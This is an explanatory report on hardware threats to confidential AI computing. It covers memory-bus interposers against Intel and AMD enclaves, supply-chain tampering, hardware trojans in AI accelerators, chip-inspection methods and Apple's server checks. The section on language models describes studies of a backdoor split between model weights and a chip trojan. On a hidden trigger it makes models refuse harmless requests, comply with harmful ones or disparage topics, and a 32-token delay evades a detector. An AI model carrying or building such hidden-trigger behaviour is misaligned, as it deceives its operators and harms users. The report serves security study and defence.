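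### The makers' replies and a supply-chain attacker

Intel said its memory encryption was not meant to stop attacks like WireTap and Battering RAM, and it did not issue an entry for them in the public register of vulnerabilities. It pointed to the paper by Johnson and colleagues, which supports its position. According to a table in that paper, server SGX does not protect the integrity or freshness of memory against hardware attacks, and its encryption keeps data secret only from someone who sees each encrypted value once, not from someone who watches the value change. Intel kept this position in its notice on TEE.fail.

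AMD fixed BadRAM but plans no fix for the interposers. Its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) place interposer attacks outside the threat model for SEV-SNP, the published list of attacks it is supposed to resist. Nvidia reportedly replied that physical security, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduced the risk to its GPUs. TEE.fail defeated TDX, so Nvidia's answer depends mostly on physical security.

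The chipmakers disclosed these limits before the attacks, and a customer who mainly fears other tenants or a hacked hypervisor still gets useful protection. But Asad and colleagues point out that the cloud company usually owns the hardware as well as running the hypervisor. AMD's design assumes that the company's hypervisor may be hostile but that the company will not attack the hardware. That makes sense if the danger is one rogue administrator without access to the machine room, but it does little for a customer who distrusts the company itself. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article on the three interposers, criticizes the companies that use these technologies for making exaggerated promises.

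The reply is even weaker against an attacker in the supply chain, because it leaves physical security to the operator, whose guards and locks protect a server only after it arrives. The Hacker News (2025) notes in its report on WireTap that someone could install the interposer through a supply-chain attack. An operator might then lock up a server that had already been tampered with and assure customers, in good faith, that nobody could have touched it.

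Such an attack would be harder to carry out in practice than in the laboratory. WireTap and TEE.fail used recording equipment that an attacker would have to shrink and hide, and the hidden device would need a way to send out the data it collected. Battering RAM's circuit is simpler, and BadRAM needs no circuit, so those two suit a tampered shipment better. Both still require the attacker to control software on the server later. The attacker could gain that control through a flaw in the baseboard management controller or an accomplice on the operator's staff.

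An attacker might also use the interposer before delivery and then remove it. If an Intel server has already generated its keys, or the attacker switches it on to generate them, 15 minutes could be enough to copy the attestation key. The server would arrive with no parts added or missing. Its attestations would be genuine, but the attacker could use the copied key to produce equally convincing ones from any other machine.

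### Why processors don't check for old data

A processor can detect some substitutions by storing a check value with each piece of data. It calculates the value from the data, the address and a secret key, so a check value moved from address 2 to address 1 will not match. But *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026), a paper on protecting AI chips, explains that check values alone do not stop an attacker from restoring old data. The attacker can restore the old check value too, and the two will still match.

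To catch this, the processor has to count its writes to each address. In the toy memory, the count for address 2 would be three, so the processor would reject P2, which came from an earlier count. If the count is also used in the encryption, YES gets a new code each time it is written, which removes the repeats that WireTap and TEE.fail relied on.

A processor has no room for a separate count for every address in a large memory, so it must keep the counts in memory, where an attacker could alter them. Designers therefore use an integrity tree, which protects groups of counts with further counts and check values, adding levels until the few at the top fit inside the chip.

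The original SGX, for desktop computers, had an integrity tree. Johnson and colleagues explain that each further level covers eight times as much memory but takes up space and requires more memory reads to check each piece of data. Early SGX protected about 128 megabytes. To protect a terabyte, the same design would need five more levels, since four would cover only 512 gigabytes. Intel dropped the tree from its server version so that SGX could protect large memories without slowing them too much.

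Bringing back stronger encryption would not stop every attack, because encrypting the contents of memory does not hide the addresses a program visits. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an earlier attack, on an SGX processor, that used the order of those addresses. In a single run, the attack leaked most of the sensitive data from a spell-checker and from a program that stores data for websites.

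Intel offers a partial remedy, called cryptographic integrity mode, on its fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores (Intel, 2026). The processor adds a 29-bit check value, so random data would pass about once in 537 million attempts. Intel says this gives additional protection against aliases, including those that Battering RAM creates. However, the mode cannot confirm that data is current, and Intel disclosed that Fortanix, a security company, had reported a possible attack in which an interposer replays old data. The check value also does not hide repeated data. Intel lists both processor families as affected by TEE.fail.

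De Meulemeester and colleagues see two thorough solutions. One is strong encryption with freshness checks, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned. The other is to build the memory into the same package as the processor, leaving no slot for an interposer, though they note that this limits the amount of memory and makes it hard to change. Nvidia's data centre GPUs already have their main memory in the package, but the server's main processor still needs separate memory modules.

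AI may allow a version of the first solution with less overhead. A model's weights usually stay the same while it answers questions, so the processor does not have to count frequent changes to them. Training constantly rewrites the weights and would still need the full protection. In *TEE Anchor*, a proposal for proving who manages a server, Sakurai (2026) judges that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic at present.

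### Proving which data centre a machine is in

Until the hardware improves, customers depend on guards, locked racks and cameras to keep interposers out, but a remote customer cannot see any of these. An attestation does not show whether the processor is in a well-run data centre or a private garage. Timing a signal, as proposed for tracking exported chips, can locate a machine to within hundreds of kilometres but cannot identify the building.

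The main alternative is for the data centre's owner to publish a signed list of its processors. Each processor has a unique number, which appears in the attestation or the chipmaker's certificates. In Sakurai's design, the owner signs a certificate for each number, and the customer checks that the number in the attestation has one. On an Intel TDX server, this added about 5 milliseconds. The dishonest company in the earlier example would fail this check if it claimed to use a reputable cloud, because its stolen key belongs to a processor that is not on the cloud's list.

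Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) set out its format in a July draft standard, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. AMD lets approved cloud providers use a signing key that identifies them. According to Flashbots, a group that researches cryptocurrency systems, Google now has a public registry where anyone can check whether an Intel TDX machine is one of Google's.

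*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links the processor's attestation to one from a second security chip on the server, for which the cloud provider has issued a certificate. An attacker then has to defeat two independent sources of proof. But the check is slower, taking 300 to 550 milliseconds according to Sakurai, and it depends on the second chip, which has had its own vulnerabilities.

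An alliance of companies is trying to avoid relying on the owner's word by having its members verify where each machine is, sometimes by visiting it, and vote on adding it to a shared register. One member, zkVerify (2025), described the first verification ceremony, which covered five machines at two hosting companies. This is stronger evidence than an owner's list, but visiting machines a few at a time would be very slow for a data centre with thousands of servers.

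In all these schemes, the customer still has to trust somebody's physical security, usually the operator's. A list also shows who registered a machine but not where it is today, so the owner must remove servers it sells, scraps or loses. Sakurai's design lets the owner do this without waiting for the chipmaker.

Neither proposal covers tampering before delivery. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the machine reaches the provider uncompromised, and Sakurai makes the owner responsible for its own purchasing. If somebody copied a server's attestation key during shipping, the owner could unknowingly add that server to its list, and forgeries made with the copied key would then also pass the location check.

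Sakurai suggests that the owner reset such keys when installing a server, which would make earlier copies much less useful. The identifying numbers are also a problem, and Sakurai leaves numbers that an owner can reset to future work. A reset also does nothing about an interposer that is still in the server. To find one, somebody has to open the case, remove the modules and compare them and their slots with a trusted example. This should expose a separate board like those in the studies, but it could miss a circuit inside what looks like an ordinary memory module. The operator could instead replace the server's original modules with ones that have locked chips, from a supplier that does not know which servers they are for.

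## AI chips altered during design or manufacture

A hardware trojan is an unwanted circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. Nobody can remove it from the finished chip, and it leaves no extra part on the board for an inspector to find. Researchers have designed several trojans for AI accelerators and tested them in simulation, but their studies are not evidence that anyone has put one into a chip in use.

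### A trigger and an effect

Most trojans have two parts. The trigger is a circuit that detects a particular condition, and the effect is what the chip then does, such as leaking a key or giving a wrong answer. Until the condition occurs, the chip behaves like a clean one and passes its tests.

If the trigger is one exact 64-bit value, trying all 2^64 possibilities on one chip takes centuries, even at a billion a second. The chance that N random tests include the right one is about

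N / 2^64

A full day of testing gives N = 8.64 × 10^13 and a chance of about one in 210,000. If many chips had the same trojan, the tester could split the work among them. With 10,000 chips, each trying a different range of values, the search would take about three weeks. But an attacker who expected this could make the trojan require two exact values in a row, which would make the search impractical even with a million chips.

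A trojan usually affects every chip of a design or batch, unlike an implant in a single server, so a buyer can look for one by destroying and examining a single GPU. But the other GPUs can't serve as a reference for comparison if they all have the same trojan, and any other reference for a commercial GPU is hard to get.

### HAMLOCK: half in the model, half in the chip

A trojan would need a lot of circuitry to recognise a picture or a sentence by itself. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the AI model to recognise the input.

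The attacker in this study is a company hired to put a customer's trained model onto a custom accelerator. The company can read and change the model's weights, and it controls the chip's design or manufacture. The customer may have trained the model or downloaded one that an accomplice had already altered. The study covers chips for small devices and vehicles and explicitly excludes commercial GPUs.

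The researchers used three standard image classifier designs (LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) and four collections of images, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. The trigger was a small square of pixels added to the picture. The researchers adjusted each model slightly so that between one and three of its internal values rose sharply when the square was present. On an ordinary chip, this did not change the model's answers. The altered chip had a small circuit that detected this rise and pushed the result towards a category the attacker had chosen.

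With the trojan active, the version that monitored a single value put every triggered image in the attacker's category, and the version that monitored three values did so for 93% to 100% of them. Without the trojan, at most 0.6% of triggered images ended up there. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

The team used commercial design software to estimate the circuit's size on a 45-nanometre process, an old generation of chip manufacturing, but did not make a chip. The circuit added at most 0.1% to the accelerator's area and between almost nothing and 3.4% to its power use. The highest power figure was for a very small accelerator that drew 0.7 milliwatts, so the same circuit would be unnoticeable in the power use of a larger chip.

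Amgain and colleagues tested several defences on the model. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two scanners for backdoored models, detected nothing. Two other tools, which examine the model's internal behaviour to detect triggered images, did no better than chance, although they caught most triggered images when the whole backdoor was in the software. Retraining the model and pruning its less active parts left the attack working about 90% of the time or more.

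The paper argues that the circuit is undetectable because testers would be very unlikely to trigger it and normal variation between chips would hide its extra power use. Both arguments are reasonable, but the paper includes no hardware tests of the claim, which is not obviously true for the accelerator that uses 3.4% more power.

### Language models on a custom accelerator

In November 2026, four of the five HAMLOCK researchers and a new colleague extended the attack to language models. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) again assumes a dishonest supplier who adapts a customer's model to a custom accelerator and can change both.

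A compromised classifier only has to choose the wrong category, but a compromised language model has to write a whole coherent reply, which a tiny circuit cannot store. The researchers therefore put the unwanted behaviour into the model's weights and made it depend on an internal signal that the model almost never produces on its own. When the chip detects the trigger, it supplies that signal once, and the model then generates the reply.

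They tried to produce three effects: refusing a harmless request, complying with a harmful one, and expressing dislike of whatever topic the user raised. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the attack succeeded with the trojan active.

| Effect | GPT-2-XL | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless request | not tested | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Complies with a harmful request | not tested | 82.4% | 82.0% |
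| Expresses dislike of the topic | 93.7% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Without the trojan, the altered models behaved this way on at most 9.4% of triggered prompts. The attack also worked on larger models, with success rates of 78% to 96% on Llama-2-70B and 69% to 93% on a DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters. All of these models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

The trigger can also be a word that the model itself writes, because an accelerator can distinguish between reading a prompt and writing a reply. For example, if a user asked for an AI assistant recommendation, the model might start refusing as soon as it had written "OpenAI". A filter that checked only prompts would miss this trigger. This version of the trojan produced refusals in more than 99% of triggered cases.

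When active, the trojan also made the models refuse more ordinary prompts, which an operator might notice. Refusals rose from about 10% to 17% on Qwen2.5-3B, but by only about one percentage point on Llama-2-7B.

The researchers added the trojan to an open-source accelerator design for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. According to the design software, the number of lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic elements, rose from 232,998 to 233,002, and estimated power rose by 0.07%. Four extra tables are too few for the whole trojan, which compares pairs of 32-bit numbers. A single comparison has 64 input bits, and a lookup table usually has six inputs. The software probably saved some tables elsewhere, and the researchers note that the counts vary between runs. The trojan appears small enough to go unnoticed within this variation.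 However, the design was for a model of only about 260,000 parameters, so the hardware and power figures come from a very different system than the success rates.

Amgain and colleagues tried nine defences on the model or its replies. The scanners for backdoored models found nothing, and retraining the model with a method called CROW left the attack's success rates above 83%. One defence, BEAT, did detect 93% to 97% of the triggered harmful requests when the harmful text began immediately. BEAT compares the start of a model's replies with a known refusal, and its detection rate fell to between 5% and 12% when the attacker delayed the harmful text by 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to the abstract, the attack evades representative defences without being adapted to them, but it needed this delay to evade BEAT.

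The hardware evidence is thinner. The paper mainly explains why existing detectors should miss the trojan. One kind of detector looks for signals that rarely change, but each comparison in this trojan is true about half the time, and only the combination is rare. In simulation, 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs never activated the trojan, but this was a very short test, equivalent to a ten-thousandth of a second at the rate in the 64-bit example. The researchers did not test a physical chip for unusual power use or timing.

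### What a check of the model file misses

In both attacks, the model file contains only half of the backdoor. If a scanner runs the file on trusted hardware, even an input with the correct trigger produces a normal answer, because that hardware lacks the other half.

If the customer could read the weights back from the finished accelerator, comparing their hash with the original file's would reveal whether the supplier had altered the model. However, suppliers often convert weights to another number format during installation, which changes the hash even if they haven't tampered with the model. The comparison would also miss any tampering that happened before the customer downloaded the model, because the altered file's hash would match the published one.

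The customer therefore has to test the model and the accelerator together. One way is to rerun a random sample of real requests on another supplier's hardware and compare the answers. Comparing two servers with the same accelerator would not help, because both would have the trojan. The customer would soon see a difference if the trigger were a common word, such as a company's name, but would probably miss a trigger that the attacker used only once.

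An operator who loads its own models onto commercial GPUs is harder to attack in this way. A GPU runs many different models, and software assigns each calculation to a part of the chip. A trojan in the GPU would have to find the right values among billions, unless the attacker also controlled that software. A GPU trojan built for a simpler purpose, such as leaking an encryption key, would not need an altered model.

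### Circuits that wear out early

A trojan can also work without a trigger. Transistors slow down with use, and *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) studies how an attacker could make this happen faster. The attacker in the paper is a dishonest chip factory or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, and the chip must still pass its maker's final tests.

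The attacker swaps the two inputs of some of the chip's adders. This doesn't change the answer, because A + B equals B + A, but it changes which transistors spend the most time under electrical stress. If the swaps are in the right places, a few transistors age much faster than the rest. Eventually these transistors become too slow to finish a calculation before the chip starts the next one, and some answers come out wrong.

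Heidary and Joardar simulated this attack on the multipliers in a systolic array, the grid of arithmetic units used in accelerators such as Google's TPU. They used data for a 22-nanometre process and did not build a chip. The attack adds almost no area because it only reroutes existing wires. After four simulated years, average accuracy had fallen by 51 percentage points for image classifiers, 26 for a model that classifies chemical compounds and 14 for BERT, a small language model. BERT's accuracy had less room to fall because its task was to classify sentences as positive or negative, and guessing would get about half of them right.

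The only safeguard in the simulation was a guard band, the extra time that designers allow for ageing, set to cover four years of normal wear. It kept accuracy steady at first but ran out early on the altered chips. The study did not test any way to find the altered wiring.

An operator has a good chance of noticing such a chip once it starts to fail. In the mildest version of the attack that the study examined for errors, about 3% of possible multiplications in an 8-bit multiplier were likely to go wrong after four years. At that rate, a hundred random multiplications would have about a 95% chance of including an error. Regular tests with known answers should therefore find the problem, and running the chip more slowly would give the aged transistors time to finish. But the operator could not tell from the tests whether the cause was sabotage or poor manufacturing, and by then every accelerator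 in that batch might be failing at about the same time.

### Comparing a chip with its design

The most direct way to find a trojan added at the factory is to photograph the chip's circuits and compare the images with the design. A CT scan of an assembled device is far too coarse for this. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the method with an electron microscope on four chips from successive manufacturing generations.

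Designers build most digital logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple function. They fill the gaps with filler cells, which do no computing. One group of researchers, the red team, created ten differences between each chip and its design file to stand in for trojans. In four places, the chip had a working cell where the file showed filler, and in the other six, it had a different working cell from the one in the file. To find the differences, the blue team ground and etched away the back of each chip until the cells were visible, photographed them, and used software to compare the images with the file.

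| Process | Cells in the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced most of the false alarms. A person would still have had to look at only a few hundred suspicious cells out of that chip's almost 1.5 million. Dust or debris affected 161 cells across the four chips.

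Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, hoped that machine learning, cleaner rooms and microscopes designed for chips would improve the results, according to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same images, supports part of this. Its method identified each cell by the positions of its vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 images of each cell type to remove noise. It found every change in the original test, including the three the blue team had missed, and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

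But the red team had placed its changes at random. A skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike, and Dorschel and colleagues found pairs with different functions but identical via patterns. They found five such pairs in the 28-nanometre library, one each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries, and none in the 65-nanometre library, though some pairs there were very similar. In most cases, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. A sharper image of the same layer would not distinguish the identical pairs, because their vias are in the same places.

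To show what an attacker could do, the researchers altered the design of a small open-source processor. Changing two cells in the 28-nanometre version was enough to make it treat every program as fully trusted. They did not manufacture the processor. Testing whether an ordinary program could read protected memory would immediately reveal the change. A change that took effect only after a rare trigger would need more cells.

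The chip's designer can avoid using both cells in each identical pair, so that an attacker has no lookalike to swap in. For the 28-nanometre processor, this added only 0.013% to the area and 0.022% to the power. A buyer cannot make this change to a finished GPU.

Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as cells shrink further. The smallest features in either study were from the 28-nanometre generation, which entered production around 2011 and is several generations older than the processes used for current AI accelerators. Nvidia's H100 GPU also has a much larger area to check, at 814 square millimetres, or about 850 times the area examined on the 28-nanometre chip. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph it, and the same false-alarm rate would produce about 300,000 wrongly flagged cells. Several microscopes could share the work,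 but the H100's smaller features would require more detailed images.

The method can also miss changes in other parts of the chip. It examines the layer of cells at the bottom, but the ageing attack leaves those cells in place and swaps the wires above them. Changes to a transistor's chemistry would also be invisible without special imaging.

Above all, the inspector needs the chip's design file, but Nvidia does not give customers the layouts of its GPUs. A buyer could pay a laboratory to compare images of GPUs from different batches, which might reveal that a factory had started altering them. But if every batch contained the trojan, the images would match. It would be more realistic for Nvidia to give the file to an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement and for the buyer to choose which GPUs the laboratory opens.

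### Looking through the silicon with infrared light

In 2023, Andrew Huang, who wrote the bunniestudios essay on trustable hardware, proposed a method of inspecting chips that leaves them working. Silicon is opaque to visible light but lets some infrared through, so Huang shone infrared light onto the backs of chips and photographed their circuits with a lightly modified digital camera. The chip can stay on its circuit board if it is mounted face down with its back exposed.

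The infrared images are much less detailed than electron microscope images. Huang used light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres, and a microscope in air cannot separate details much closer together than half the wavelength, about 500 nanometres. On the 28-nanometre chip in Puschner and colleagues' study, the average cell covered an area about 800 nanometres square. An infrared image might show a cell's presence, but not the pattern of vias that identifies it. On a modern GPU, several cells would blur into one spot.

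Huang suggests combining infrared images of the chip with its built-in self-tests. A self-test can check small circuits in detail, but an attacker could add circuitry that fakes a good result. If faking it convincingly takes a lot of extra circuitry, an infrared image should reveal the larger block. This method would work best on a fairly simple chip with a published design. It would not find a swapped cell or a rerouted wire, and it could miss a small trojan scattered among ordinary logic.

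A GPU buyer could try to detect alterations by photographing the chip. Data centre GPUs usually have the back of the silicon facing the cooler, so a technician could remove the cooler and take a picture, at some risk to the GPU and its warranty. The buyer could compare pictures of GPUs bought at different times to see whether their large blocks matched, but would need Nvidia's floor plan of the chip to find out whether every block belonged there. Some accelerators also stack one piece of silicon on another, which makes the lower one much harder to see.

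### Using the factory's own measurements

Chip factories already measure and photograph wafers throughout production to find defects before spending more money on a flawed wafer. IBM has worked on using data gathered during fabrication to look for tampering too. The factory can examine each layer before the next one covers it, without destroying any chips. It can also notice unexpected changes in electrical measurements from one batch to the next, which might point to altered chemistry.

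To recognise a malicious change, the analyst must compare these measurements with the approved design or with wafers already known to be good. The measurements must also be trustworthy. The method could expose a single engineer who secretly altered a mask, because that engineer might not be able to change the records of every inspection machine. If the factory's managers were involved, however, they could supply images of clean wafers. Signing each record as the machine produces it would make later changes detectable, but would not prove which wafer had been in the machine.

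This information belongs to the factory and its customer, the chip designer. Factories also keep it secret from competitors because it shows how well their manufacturing process works, so a buyer of finished GPUs is unlikely to see any of it. At most, a large buyer could reasonably ask the designer to check the records and let an outside auditor confirm that it did.

### AI review of the design

Finding a trojan that was already in the approved design requires reading the source code that describes the circuits. A large accelerator has too much code for a few people to check line by line, so researchers are trying to automate some of the work.

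*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys these efforts and describes a trial of an automated workflow on one module of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator design. The module receives requests to change the accelerator's settings and passes them to other parts. A language model listed what needed protection, suggested possible attacks, and wrote tests, which a simulator then ran on the design.

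The module accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. The researchers saw 30 of them arrive at another part of the accelerator, and the other went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues note that this is not necessarily a vulnerability in a finished product, because another circuit may block untrusted requests before they reach the module.

The workflow found a missing check in an untampered design, which is easier than finding a deliberately disguised circuit. The researchers planted no trojans, so the study gives no detection rate for them. They also warn that language models can invent problems, so they tested the reported problems in simulation. Rare triggers are as hard to find in simulation as in a physical test, but a reviewer with the source code can at least ask why a circuit compares its input with one particular 64-bit number.

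This kind of review requires the source code and a description of what the design is supposed to do. Anyone can download both for NVDLA, but Nvidia keeps the source code of its commercial GPUs private. A review of the source code also cannot reveal what a factory changed afterwards.

An operator that designs its own accelerators, as Google does with its TPUs, can do much more. It has the source code and the layout, can tell its engineers to avoid lookalike cells, and can send a few finished chips to a laboratory to be compared with the correct design file. It may still have to accept licensed blocks whose source code it cannot read, and it has to protect its own design files, since an intruder who altered them before manufacture could put a trojan in the reference the laboratory uses.

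## How Apple inspects the servers that run its AI

Apple designs its servers and their main chips, and has publicly described how it checks the finished machines. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers handle requests that are too demanding for the model on a user's iPhone, iPad or Mac. When a user asks for a summary of an email, for example, the email goes to a PCC server, which has to decrypt it before summarizing it.

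Intel and AMD leave skilled physical attackers out of their threat models. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical overview from 2024, includes attackers who have physical access to a server and can defeat some of its hardware protections. Apple aims to make altering many servers expensive and risky, and to limit what an attacker could gain by altering a few.

### From the factory to the certificate

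At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch, a sensor that responds when somebody opens the case. Apple does this to every server, not just a sample, so an attacker who alters only one cannot count on it going uninspected. The overview does not specify whether the images are photographs, X-rays or CT scans. The type matters because a CT scan can reveal a stacked chip that a flat X-ray misses.

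When the server reaches the data centre, staff examine it again before it can join the service. Several Apple teams cross-check data from independent sources while an outside observer monitors them. A dishonest factory worker who added a component might also be able to add it to the factory's inventory, but would find it harder to change another team's parts list.

Apple's *SOC 3* audit report (2026), which summarises an accounting firm's examination, describes how a server then gets its certificate. Apple can process thousands of servers in one signing ceremony. Staff confirm that the checking software is an approved version. It then runs five checks on each server, meant to establish that the hardware and software are intact and that the server arrived exactly as it left the factory. The software also obtains measurements (hashes) of the code running on each server and compares them with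 a public log of approved releases. Staff can repeat any check by hand.

Apple issues certificates in a ceremony in which members of three separate Apple teams must take part. The signing equipment is offline, and Apple checks that no certificates have been issued outside a ceremony.

The certificate covers keys that depend on a secret unique to each server's Secure Enclave, a security processor inside Apple's main chip. A user's device sends data only to servers whose certificates it can validate. A server that fails any of the five checks gets no certificate, so it never receives a user's request. The audit report has no information on what Apple does with rejected servers or how many it has rejected.

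### What each step would catch and miss

A visible extra component is the easiest alteration to find. If someone adds one at the factory before the imaging, comparing the images with the design should reveal it. Anyone who adds one in transit must also get past the seal and the switch, and new images would differ from the factory's images of the same machine. Comparing a server with its own earlier image is more sensitive than comparing it with another server, because two genuine servers may have parts from different suppliers. A photograph would still miss an implant hidden under a larger component.

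A substitute chip in an identical package is much harder to see. A photograph would show the same black plastic and markings. An X-ray might reveal silicon of the wrong size, but not different circuits on silicon of the right size. Apple has a better test for its own main chip, because a substitute would lack the secret in the original's Secure Enclave and could not prove that it was the same chip. Smaller chips on the board, such as those that regulate power, may have no such secret.

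Altered firmware does not appear in any image. Apple's main chip is designed to run only code that Apple has signed, and the comparison with the public log should expose an unapproved version. However, the audit report defines the part of the system that users must trust as the main chip and its software. These checks may miss firmware elsewhere, such as in a network component. An attacker who controlled that component could still disrupt the service but should see only encrypted requests, because the user's device encrypts them for the server's main chip.

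If someone altered the hardware before the reference images were taken, every later comparison will match. Design files can expose a component added to the board, unless someone has altered the files too. They would not reveal a trojan that a chip factory had put into Apple's processor. That processor would have a valid secret, run approved software and look like all the others.

The tamper switch can detect an opening only after Apple activates it. An electronic switch also needs its own power to register an opening while the server is unplugged, and an attacker may find a way into the case that the switch doesn't cover. The switch is useful mainly because an intruder has to defeat one more protection without leaving a mark.

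### Houston, rented buildings and Google Cloud

Apple used to have almost all its servers built abroad. In October 2025 it began shipping PCC servers from a new factory in Houston, as Tom's Hardware (2025) reported. This shortens the journey to its American data centres and removes a border crossing where someone could open the boxes. But a dishonest employee at the factory could still tamper with the servers, and some components may still come from abroad.

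Some PCC servers are in buildings that Apple does not run. Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provide the physical security there. Apple's previous audit report describes the same arrangement for the year that began in July 2024. The auditors did not examine these companies' controls in either period. Apple reviews the companies' own audit reports once a year. It expects them to keep camera footage of the entrances to server areas for 90 days, so if someone found an implant six months after a break-in, the recording would probably be gone.

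The largest change came on 8 June 2026, when Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of the work would run on Google Cloud. The Google Cloud servers have Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple's own servers continue to run alongside them, and the companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions are involved.

Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation must also rely on at least two roots of trust from different vendors. This is a sensible precaution after TEE.fail, because a stolen Intel key would no longer be enough to forge an attestation. Apple's announcement does not mention imaging, sealing or tamper switches for Google's servers.

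A ledger can show that a server belongs to the service, but not whether somebody altered it before Apple added it. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that the move also increases the number of vendors, firmware versions and supply chains that users must trust. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, considers confidential computing too weak to stop a hostile administrator who makes targeted attacks. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone, and keeps control over which software its users' devices will trust.

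### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check much of the software. Apple publishes the software images for PCC, the log of their measurements and a research environment that runs the software on a Mac. It also pays researchers who find flaws. But outside researchers have no equivalent way to check the hardware inspection. They cannot pick a server from a rack, open it and compare it with the factory's images.

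The best outside evidence is therefore the audit, in which the auditors concluded that Apple's controls over the process were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. They gave reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. They warned that controls can fail against persistent attackers with advanced technical means, or when a supplier's own controls break down. Both warnings apply to an intelligence service that tampers with servers. Only Apple, its business customers and members of one of its security research programmes may rely on the report. The report doesn't include a detection rate, which Apple could measure by having a separate team plant altered servers among the deliveries and counting how many the inspectors found.

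Research on the software shows that a running service can differ from its documentation. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) sent modified requests to PCC from their own devices and found that the servers did not verify the signature on one type of access token, although Apple's published source code includes that check. A token meant for a single request also worked between two and five times. Neither flaw let anyone use the service without a valid token. The researchers could discover these flaws only because anyone with a suitable Mac can send requests to PCC. Nobody outside Apple can run a similar test on its hardware inspection.

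### Why most flagged servers would be clean

Suppose that an operator inspects 10,000 servers, one of which somebody has altered. The inspection catches 90% of altered servers and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. (These are illustrative figures, not Apple's.) It will flag about 100 of the 9,999 clean servers, so the chance that any particular flagged server is the altered one is only

0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

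On average, the inspection flags 0.9 altered servers and 99.99 clean ones. If nobody had altered any server, it would still flag about 100, so a flag is very weak evidence of an attack.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate per server is hard to achieve. If each server has 2,000 components, only about one in every 200,000 comparisons can produce a false alarm. Dust, a slightly crooked part or a capacitor from a new supplier could each trigger a false alarm.

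The operator therefore needs a second, more detailed test for the flagged servers. Suppose this test catches 95% of altered servers and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones.

| Stage | Altered servers flagged, on average | Clean servers flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged server is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspection | 0.90 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Second test, on flagged servers only | 0.86 | 0.1 | About 90% |

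If the second test takes two hours, testing the flagged servers takes about 200 hours, compared with 20,000 for the whole delivery. But altered servers that pass the first inspection never get the second test, so the overall chance of catching one drops to about 86%. A more sensitive first inspection might catch 99% of altered servers but flag 500 clean ones. This would raise the overall chance to 94% and give the laboratory five times as much work.

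The table's figures depend on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. If a factory changed its capacitor supplier and nobody updated the reference images, a photograph and a CT scan could both flag the same clean servers. The second stage should therefore include a different kind of evidence, such as the maker's record of approved part changes or a copy of the firmware. An inspector who has become used to dismissing false alarms, after 60 in a row, may also dismiss the real one.

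### Handling a suspect server

If a server still looks suspicious after the second test, a spy may have tampered with it, or someone may have repaired it without documenting the work. The operator should treat the server as evidence until it knows which. If nobody has switched the server on, it should stay off, because starting it could let an implant change or erase its stored data. Staff should keep the server's box and seals and move the server to a locked room, preferably one that blocks radio signals. They should also photograph it as they found it and record everyone who handles it afterwards, because outsiders need such evidence to judge the finding, and the Supermicro dispute has lacked it.

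Investigators should take X-rays and CT scans before anyone removes a component, and leave destructive tests until last. They should copy the firmware directly from its memory chips, because a compromised server could give them a false copy. They also need to examine the connections, because, as Hudson's implant showed, the stored firmware can be clean while the BMC runs something else. They can compare the server with others from the same batch, which may contain the same alteration. Sending the suspect server back as an ordinary warranty return would lose the evidence and might warn whoever altered it.

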